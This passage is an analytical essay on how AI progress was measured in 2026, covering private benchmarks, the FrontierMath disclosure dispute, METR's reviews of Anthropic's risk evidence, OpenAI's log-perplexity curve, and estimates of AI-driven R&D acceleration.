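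His distinction is right, and METR's change from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" supports it. But his best examples are limited as evidence of transfer, because they turn judgment into a number that a developer could train on. LMCA compares a model's scores with the experts' scores, and a benchmark of research taste that he cites measures how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result. Progress on them shows that models improve quickly at judgment once somebody has found a way to score it, but it is weaker evidence about work that can't yet be scored.

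A more direct test would run the same model before and after RL on two sets of tasks, one that a program can grade and one that only experts can. If RL on checkable answers causes the gap, the gap should be small before RL and wide afterwards. A gap that is just as wide before RL would point to pre-training, missing context or the grading itself. The experiment is possible now on open model families such as OLMo 3. It would require paying experts to grade a few hundred answers without knowing which version wrote them, and the base model would need enough help with format to produce gradable answers.

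## Tests that only the developer can run

A tester needs the tasks or the model, and preferably both, to check a gain for luck, contamination or transfer. For many of the most important figures of 2026, only the developer has them. For example, a company may report that its newest model completes 60% of an internal suite of research tasks, up from 40% six months earlier, when nobody outside the company can run the suite or use the model. How far outsiders can check such a claim depends on whether the suite, the model or both are private.

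### What companies keep private, and why

Sometimes the tasks are private but the model is public. OpenAI's safety reports, for example, have included a test in which a model has to reproduce code changes made by the company's own engineers. Developers keep such tasks private partly to prevent contamination and partly because the code is a trade secret. A company's own code makes a better, more realistic test than a puzzle written for the purpose, because it is large, untidy and full of the problems its engineers face every day. Some tests are private because they contain dangerous material. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen needs an answer key that would also help that person.

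When the model is public, outsiders can write similar tasks and test it on them. If a company reports 60% on tasks from its own code and outside testers get 25% on comparable tasks from other firms' code, the company's result probably doesn't carry over to other firms' code. But the testers can't tell whether the company's tasks are easier, its scaffold is better, or its model has learned the company's style of code.

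In other cases the tasks are public but the model is unreleased. Companies have to test models before releasing them, and they hold some back as unfinished, too expensive to serve or too dangerous. Readers can see the questions and older models' scores, but they have to rely on the company's account of the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scaffold. The version that goes on sale may also differ from the one tested.

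The model and the test can also both be private. A company deciding whether to let a new model work on its training systems learns most by giving the model that kind of work. It will not want to share either the model or the code, so outsiders cannot run the test.

Without access, outsiders can't repeat the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated published tests and found that many gains from RL were far smaller than claimed, but they could do this only because the models and questions were public. Outsiders also can't compare companies. If one company's model scores 60% on its own suite and another's scores 70% on a different suite, the second suite may just have easier tasks.

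Readers can't see changes in the test either. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, and the company discovers that 20 of the unsolved tasks are broken and removes them. The same model now scores 50%. Removing broken tasks is good practice, but a reader who sees only the two scores will think the model has improved by ten points. METR's new task suite shortened the measured doubling time of the time horizon by about 20%, and readers know this because METR published the old and new estimates side by side. A higher token limit can also raise a model's score, and a company may not mention it.

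Outsiders also cannot see the results that a company leaves out. If a test appeared in last year's safety report but not in this year's, the company may have dropped it because models were already scoring near the maximum, because it cost too much to run, or because the result was embarrassing.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Even when an independent group writes the test, a developer can have privileged access to it. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of its problems, and kept nearly all of them secret to prevent contamination. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3, which it had not yet released, had scored about 25%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented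 it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder to be open with the contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. But a company that has the answers can inflate its score without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model. Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates a score in the same way.

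In January 2025 Epoch published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. When Epoch later added a harder tier of 50 problems, it kept 20 of them from OpenAI. A model that has benefited from the answers should do worse on problems whose answers its developer never had, but comparing the two groups can miss small effects. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, a comparison of 250 shared problems with 50 hidden ones has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more could be distinguished from chance.

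Epoch also tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The difference from 25% has innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold and more computing power, Epoch's set of problems had grown, and the released o3 was a different version from the one announced in December. Readers of the December announcement could not have checked any of this.

### Anthropic's risk report of February 2026

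In a more recent case, Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 that covered, among other things, the danger that its models might automate research and development. If a model could do the work of a whole field's researchers, dangerous technologies might arrive faster than people could prepare for them. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophe this way from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. Opus 4.6 was public, but Anthropic relied on private evidence from internal suites of AI research tasks and a survey of staff who had used the model.

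METR reviewed this part of the report in May, with access to some unpublished Anthropic material, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The survey in particular provided little information about the level of risk. Too few people had answered it, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how the questions were framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

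Sample size matters when a company surveys its employees. Suppose it asks 20 of them whether the model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. Even if the 20 were chosen at random, as many as 14% of all employees might say yes, at the 95% confidence level. The employees could also all be wrong, and a larger sample would not fix that.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer in its summary. In the invented survey, leaving out the missing answer would only raise the upper limit from 14% to 15%, because 19 negative answers would remain. But if the missing person would have said yes, the upper limit with one yes among 20 would be about 22%, and the company could no longer write that nobody thought the model could do the job. Readers who have only the summary, and not the individual answers, can't find such a mistake.

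Better data would not have filled a gap in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before then, and that this could contribute to the same danger. For example, a model that can't replace a single researcher but doubles every researcher's output would count as safe under Anthropic's argument, even though it would halve the time available to prepare for its successors.

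METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it probably would have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been public since February, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported that it was automating any important field of research. This was better evidence than the survey, but it existed only because the model was on sale. For a model that Anthropic used only internally, a lack of public reports would not be evidence of low risk. The evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

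METR recommended larger surveys with better wording and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. It published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the second accounts for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR directs readers to the original, which is useful because people who read only the corrected report would not learn how weak the first version was.

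### OpenAI's log-perplexity data

OpenAI's publication of November 2026 reports how well the base models behind 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI held out of their training. It contains no task scores. One of the 13 is an unreleased internal model. Most of the others are or were public in their finished form, but neither the base models nor the code is public, so nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce any of the 13 figures.

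The measure is the average prediction error introduced at the start, which Raschka stresses is not a measure of success at tasks. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *x*ᵢ is the token in position *i*, *p* is the probability the model gave it after seeing all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole text. The unit is the nat per token. A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and it equals about 1.44 bits.

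Perplexity is *e*^*L*, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. GPT-4o's log-perplexity of about 0.904 gives a perplexity of 2.47. The figure is low because much of any program is predictable. For instance, a closing bracket must eventually follow an opening one.

#### The bend in early 2026

In Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss falls 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before (0.156 a year against 0.022). Perplexity fell about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after it. They excluded OpenAI's newest model, which is internal, from the fit.

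The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A bent line has four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), and METR has at most 13 points to fit them. The steep part covers less than a year. Several points in the flat part may not be independent, since SemiAnalysis reports, without confirmation from OpenAI, that o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models share the GPT-4o base model. A company that keeps reusing a base model will show almost no progress in base-model loss, however much its products improve.

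#### Could the measurement have caused it?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov describes Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI measured loss on code. Recent models have trained on more code than older ones. If a company doubles the share of code in its training data, its models will predict code better without necessarily becoming better at law or biology.

Patel and Han (2026) met the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. To see whether training recipes or datasets had improved more, they combined the public recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. They decided that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At their largest computing budget, better data had made training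 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matter as much at OpenAI, its base models also differ in their training data, and loss on a fixed text would not compare them fairly.

Ivanov found some evidence that the choice of text matters less than this suggests. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. The correlation alone would not be convincing, because the models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a much larger model predicts all kinds of text better. The main result's stability is better evidence because that result concerns change over time. But none of the models was OpenAI's, and OpenAI may have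 changed its data mixture more than the open developers did.

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are another possible source of error. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a file of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.90 nats per token on it, for a total of 225 nats. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total stays at 225 nats but the loss per token rises to 1.00. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.225 nats, or 0.32 bits, per character in both cases.

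Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and the new tokens are longer on this code, the chart understates the progress made by 2024 and exaggerates the contrast with 2026. But the switch came almost two years before the bend, so it can't have caused the bend by itself.

OpenAI also admits that the sample of code is small. Random error probably doesn't explain a steady fall in loss, because every model predicts the same tokens and an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. The sample may also be unrepresentative, which is a more serious concern. OpenAI's engineers now write much of their code with AI agents. If agents wrote some of the held-out files, newer models trained on similar output would predict them especially well. The dates of the files would show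 whether this could be a problem.

#### Two years of delayed progress

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts that the bend is real and thinks public information largely explains it. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up its pre-training. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that the base model of GPT-6.2 came another five or six months after Spud, which is long enough for another very large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had already accumulated. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but considers it the default explanation and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

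OpenAI's loss had been lower before, which also supports gw. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Part of the fall in 2026, perhaps a fifth, therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level that one very large and expensive model had already reached.

Anthropic also published its own curve, on 4 December. According to Techkoll's summary of a comment METR added to its analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had not fallen behind in pre-training should show a smaller bend. But if Anthropic's smaller bend is real, something besides OpenAI's backlog must have improved pre-training at both companies. AI agents that help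 with the research could be part of it, as could larger computing clusters.

If gw is right, the acceleration should be temporary. Averaged over the period from February 2024 to November 2026, METR's two slopes give a fall of about 0.06 a year, well below the recent 0.156. A backlog can be used up only once, so the fall in OpenAI's loss should soon slow to roughly that average. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall should stay as steep or get steeper. Losses for the next two or three base models will help distinguish between these explanations, provided that OpenAI publishes them for the same code.

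### The case for a shared measure

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform common safety standards. He argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a good predictor. Progress in training predictors should then explain much of the progress in everything else.

There is some evidence for his view. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a nearly linear relationship, across a range of language models, between average benchmark scores and the number of bits the models needed per character of text. However,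 that study came out before o1, when companies had not yet used RL on a large scale.

Loss also avoids many problems with benchmarks. It doesn't depend on a scaffold, a number of attempts or a grader, so a company has fewer settings to change. It also reflects improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. If a company learns to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, its loss stays the same even though it uses less compute. A METR employee quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since better efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

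Loss is harder to interpret than a test score. In the same post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Equal falls in loss also need not mean equal gains in ability. Some of any text is unpredictable in principle, such as a programmer's choice between two equally good names, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, GPT-4o's loss would have been about 0.30 above it, and a fall of 0.156 would close half of that gap in one year. If the floor were 0.20, the same fall would close less than a quarter of the gap.

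Comparing companies is harder still, because each one measures loss on its own code. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that this rules out comparing the levels but allows comparing the slopes. But the slopes also depend on the sample. Suppose one company's sample matches another's except that half its tokens are standard licence notices, which every model predicts perfectly. All its losses would be half as large, and the yearly falls of 0.022 and 0.156 would become 0.011 and 0.078. The ratio between them would still be about seven. The proportional change in a company's own slope is therefore safer to compare than the slope itself, though it still depends on the sample if some kinds of text have become easier to predict than others.

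Using the same text for every model would help, but companies will not hand over their private code, and a public text soon ends up in training data. Ivanov avoided this by using text written after all his models' training data ended, which works only until the next generation of models. The text would also have to be varied. Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) warn in *RUMO* against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. Their benchmark measures it on 585 kinds, from the *New York Times* website to a Reddit forum about depression.

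The objections are stronger when the measure becomes a limit, because companies then have a reason to influence it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to oaoage, one drawback is that a company can change the figure through its choice of training setup and test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, no matter how capable it is. A company might find a subtler version of this trick and nominally stay within the limit. Lorica also reports a concern that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

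### What a base-model measure shows about post-training

OpenAI measured each model before post-training, so its figures contain no direct information about that stage. Running the finished models on the same code would not help much, because RL teaches a model to produce answers that succeed and often makes it worse at predicting text that people wrote. A finished model can therefore be far more useful than its base model despite having a higher loss.

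But outsiders can use the figures to see which base models are about equally good, which gives them a rough version of the controlled comparison they can't run on closed models. If two models have the same base loss and one scores much higher on tests, better prediction can't explain the difference. oaoage lists three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with almost the same loss and scores of 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index. More RL is the most likely explanation for the ten-point gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also reason at length before answering. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equally good base models, however, since two models can predict code equally well and still differ in what they know about chemistry.

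Ivanov applies the same reasoning to all 19 open-weight models at once. He fits the equation

index = *a* + *b* · *L* + *c* · *t*,

where *L* is the base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, *t* is the finished model's release date, and the index is the ECI. The number of interest is *c*, the yearly gain among models with equally good base models. It comes to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in the same era, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall. The interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else.

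The equation doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, so the 52% can't be read as the share of progress that comes from it. The term *c* includes everything that improved with time and doesn't show up in the loss, such as longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. The term *b* includes some of the benefit of post-training, since RL may achieve more on a better base model. Later models also tend to have lower losses, which makes it hard to separate the two effects with a sample of 19.

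If OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster in February 2026, as its data suggest, benchmark scores should have started rising faster too. Techkoll reports no break at that time in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its index score was ten points higher. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year should raise the score by roughly 56 points a year. The frontier has actually gained about 14 to 17 points a year. One pair of models is a weak basis for a conversion rate, but the rate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three to explain the gap, even if post-training had added nothing in 2026.

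Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so they measure the combined effect. For example, an index might have gained 12 points from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction in 2025, then 4 and 10 respectively in 2026. The total gain would be 14 points in both years, so the index would show no change in trend.

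If that is right, reasoning training added much less in 2026 than in 2025, and faster pre-training hid the slowdown. The data would look the same if Ord is right and the fall in loss mostly reflects more training on code, or if each further fall in loss now improves ability less than it did for GPT-4.5. Limiting answer length would help distinguish these explanations. If METR's researchers are right, scores on tests that allow only a few tokens per answer should have started rising faster in early 2026, in other subjects as well as code.

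## Estimating a company's pace from its internal scores

OpenAI's loss figures are for base models, so they don't show how fast a company's finished models are improving. The fullest public estimate of that for any one company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR published the chart behind its main estimate, and outsiders have since redrawn it to see how much the result depends on which models are included.

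### What METR examined

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic (12 August to 29 October) with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists separate metrics for pre-training and RL, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model among the data.

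METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The assessment came at a delicate time for Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down during the assessment.

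METR did not test the unreleased models, and it neither asked for nor received a chance to try them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic produced the scores, and METR analysed them and questioned the people who could explain them. METR could therefore have missed an error in how Anthropic ran its benchmarks.

### Fitting a change of slope

The main estimate requires an AECI score and a date for each model. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees first had access to it.

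The estimated pace depends on whether you use the dates employees got the models or the dates the company released them. Suppose the newer of two models scores 10 points higher and employees got it four months after the older one, which is a pace of 30 points a year. If the company held the newer model back for longer and released the two six months apart, the release dates give a pace of only 20 points a year.

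The next step is to fit a line that may bend. The simplest equation for this is

score = *a* + *b* · *t* + *d* · max(0, *t*),

where *t* is the time in years since the bend (negative for earlier models), *a* is the level at the bend, *b* is the yearly gain before it, and *d* is the extra yearly gain after it. A computer finds the values that bring the line closest to the scores. The acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one, or (*b* + *d*)/*b*.

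METR estimated that Anthropic's progress after October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

To see why the interval is so wide, suppose a company's best model scored 135 in October 2024 and 179 in October 2026, and its October 2025 score is uncertain by three points either way.

| Score in October 2025 | Earlier gain per year | Later gain per year | Acceleration factor |
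|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 12 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |
| 153 | 18 | 26 | 1.4 |

A small error in a score near the bend has a large effect on the ratio of the two slopes because it moves them in opposite directions. It also makes the interval lopsided, since a score three points too low raises the factor by 0.7, while one three points too high lowers it by 0.5. Real fits use more models, which helps, but Anthropic had a rather slow stretch just before late 2025. Brinsa reports METR's caution that this could make the later increase look larger than it is.

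#### Checking the slope

dprkay, who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart several times, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by METR's factor of 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. The AECI scores that oaoage lists agree with this, since Anthropic gained ten points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

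The slope matches Epoch's public index less well. If Anthropic gained 15 points a year from June 2024 to October 2025 and 29 a year after that, it gained about 47 points by September 2026. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best public model rose from 130 to 164 over the same period, a gain of 34. The difference may be partly because Anthropic doesn't release its strongest models, and partly because the two indices use different benchmarks, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

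The ratio of the slopes can still agree. The doubling of the slope in late 2025 that nostalgebraist pointed out appears on the ordinary ECI, without any internal models. At that ratio, the 34 points divide into about 11 a year before October 2025 and 21 a year after it. The doubling is the best public support for METR's figure because it comes from scores Anthropic doesn't control, but nostalgebraist calls the public data sparse and noisy.

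### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that it leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the fit and how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. With other assumptions about difficulty, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

Such an assumption can change the estimate. Suppose a company's best model solves the easiest 70 of 100 tasks one year, the easiest 80 the next, and the easiest 90 the year after. If difficulty rises by equal steps from task to task, the two gains are equal and the factor is 1.0. If difficulty follows a bell curve, most tasks are close together near the middle and the hardest are far apart. The second gain then spans about 1.4 times as much difficulty as the first, which is an acceleration of about 40% from the same scores.

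This range is a numerical example of Lewis's objection about unequal intervals. METR said that most of its alternatives fit the data about equally well, so we can't use the benchmark scores to choose among them. If the true figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The AECI alone is not enough to rule out a small speed-up, though the range isn't a confidence interval and METR didn't treat either end as being as likely as 1.9.

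#### Including other developers

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4, possibly because OpenAI had already been improving faster than Anthropic. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI gained about 24 points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, while Anthropic gained 15. A pace of 29 points a year is a smaller increase over OpenAI's earlier pace than over Anthropic's.

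Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its 2024 and 2025 models were. Some of the later rise would then only correct for this, and the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then exaggerate how fast the field was moving earlier, and 1.9 may be the better figure for Anthropic.

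The timing that nostalgebraist describes suggests a third reading, in which all the scores are right. OpenAI sped up in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, and Anthropic sped up at the end of it. The field as a whole would then show a smaller change after October 2025 than Anthropic does, so 1.9 would be the right figure for Anthropic's change of pace and 1.4 for the frontier's.

METR's overall judgment was less precise than the index result. The team settled on about twice the earlier pace, though not unanimously, and said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That judgment also drew on evidence other than benchmarks, much of which readers can't see.

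### One jump or a steeper line

A single large improvement can look like a lasting change of pace. Imagine that a company's models gain 15 points a year and reach 150 in October 2025. The company then finishes a new model every two months for a year. Six months in, it switches to a larger kind of model, which adds 10 points on top of the usual gain, and afterwards it continues at 15 points a year. A straight line that starts at 150 and is fitted to the six new scores rises by about 27 points a year, or 1.8 times the earlier pace, even though the pace rose for only one model.

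We can tell the two cases apart by scoring later models. In the six months after the switch, this company gains 7.5 points, while a company that really improves by 27 points a year gains 13.5. If each model's score has a standard error of two points, the gain between two models has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The six-point difference is only about twice that, so one more model may not be enough, but several will be.

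Anthropic's record fits this description closely. In 2026 it introduced Mythos, a family of models above Opus, previously its largest. Mowshowitz was always sceptical that Mythos was a single step with no other change in pace, but he grants that the public models alone allow a case for it. The unreleased models make that case much harder to defend. One of them may be the "Model 2" in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which appeared to be stronger than Mythos and which Anthropic did not plan to release. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated factor from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Brinsa likewise reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

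dprkay's versions of the chart explore what lies between these two accounts. One allows both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope after it, and the slope comes out at 1.63 times the earlier one. This matches the data quite well. A further version starts the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and more time to train its successor. The factor is then 1.69. If Mythos really was a jump, these figures are better estimates of the current pace than 1.9 is.

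If Mythos is left out altogether, the remaining line, mostly Opus models, rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line above it. At those rates the two lines would soon cross, so the difference in pace can't last long if Mythos is to remain the stronger family. dprkay suspects that Opus has been catching up partly through distillation from Mythos, in which case its slope, the steepest on the chart, would be temporary.

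When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry, it prepared its data in four ways to see whether the result changed. One version kept only models that beat every earlier release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are reasonable arguments for both. The first keeps a model that sets a record partly through luck but drops an equally good model that had bad luck. The second avoids this problem but includes weaker models that were never meant to advance the frontier.

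If dprkay is also right that two unreleased models on METR's chart each share a pre-trained model with a public one, the models in each pair aren't independent evidence. Counting them as separate successes would then make the recent trend look better supported than it is. The gap within each pair equals about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about a factor of roughly two today, but that the figure was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. It is a plausible compromise, though a handful of points with wide error bars can't do much to confirm it. dprkay also allows that the bend may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

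### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic moves at twice its earlier pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, so without AI's help the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

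After seeing Anthropic's compute figures, METR was much more confident in ruling out one other cause, faster growth in training compute. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier slope includes its effect. If a company quadruples its compute every year, both before and after that date, the extra compute keeps adding roughly the same number of points each year. Compute can steepen the line only if it starts to grow faster, say tenfold a year.

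That doesn't fully rule out a jump. dprkay finds it hard to explain without one why an early Mythos model was so much better than Opus 4.7, and suggests Mythos may have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. A company's compute can follow a steady trend overall while individual models fall above or below it.

#### How much faster the researchers would have to be

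Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster software progress would have to be to explain METR's result. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In her account, a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software (the algorithms and designs that researchers improve). If compute and software each supplied half of the earlier pace, and compute has kept growing at its old rate, then software progress must triple for the overall pace to double. If software supplied two thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast.

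Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress depends on the square root of their product. If AI speeds up only the labour, labour must become nine times as productive for software progress to triple. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises this to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this figure is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report.

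Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that nothing else changed. When a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, it has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. This is different from the compute that trains the final models, which METR ruled out. If labour and experiment compute both triple, software progress triples, and the researchers need to be only three times as productive instead of nine.

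Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% would give AI's help with the labour a 44% share, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Anthropic may have bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, in which case AI deserves some credit for the compute's contribution as well as its own. That is a good objection to separating the two in a forecast. The distinction still matters for policy, as Tadepalli argues, because a government could restrict compute for experiments more easily than it could make researchers stop using AI. His argument depends on how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew, which the company's own figures would show better than any formula.

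#### The other candidates

Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who pointed to hiring, one ranking it first and the other putting it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation that the report gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can't tell whether this was the late start on large-scale RL that nostalgebraist proposes, a fix to some problem in pre-training, or something nobody outside has thought of.

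METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If RL or hiring raised the pace at first and AI later added its own effect, the line should have bent a second time, unless the first cause faded as the second grew. dprkay's guess of 1.5 followed by 2 would fit a second bend, and so might several of the redacted figures. Judging by the public chart alone, a single early cause that is still operating explains the data about as well as METR's account.

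#### Why the result does not isolate post-training

The AECI measures finished models, so a better base model and better post-training both raise it. Suppose that before October 2025 pre-training added 5 points a year and post-training added 10. The later pace of 29 points a year could come from pre-training adding 19 and post-training 10, from pre-training adding 5 and post-training 24, or from any split in between. METR's factor is about the same in every case.

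For part of the earlier period, the nearly equal losses of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet suggest that most of the gain came after pre-training. METR's two slopes don't show how much of the gain came from each stage in the year after October 2025. The 80% figure doesn't either, because AI agents can speed up work on both stages. dprkay expects improvements in pre-training methods to take longer to affect the scores than improvements in post-training, and guesses that the extra delay is three to six months. If so, AI's help with pre-training during the summer of 2026 had barely begun to affect the scores when METR finished its work.

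### What readers have to take on trust

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

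Readers of the public version can check how the slopes were calculated from the scores, and can compare the public models' scores with Epoch's. They have to trust the unreleased models' scores, the finding about training compute, and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. They also have to trust METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats that finding as one of the main results. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

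METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

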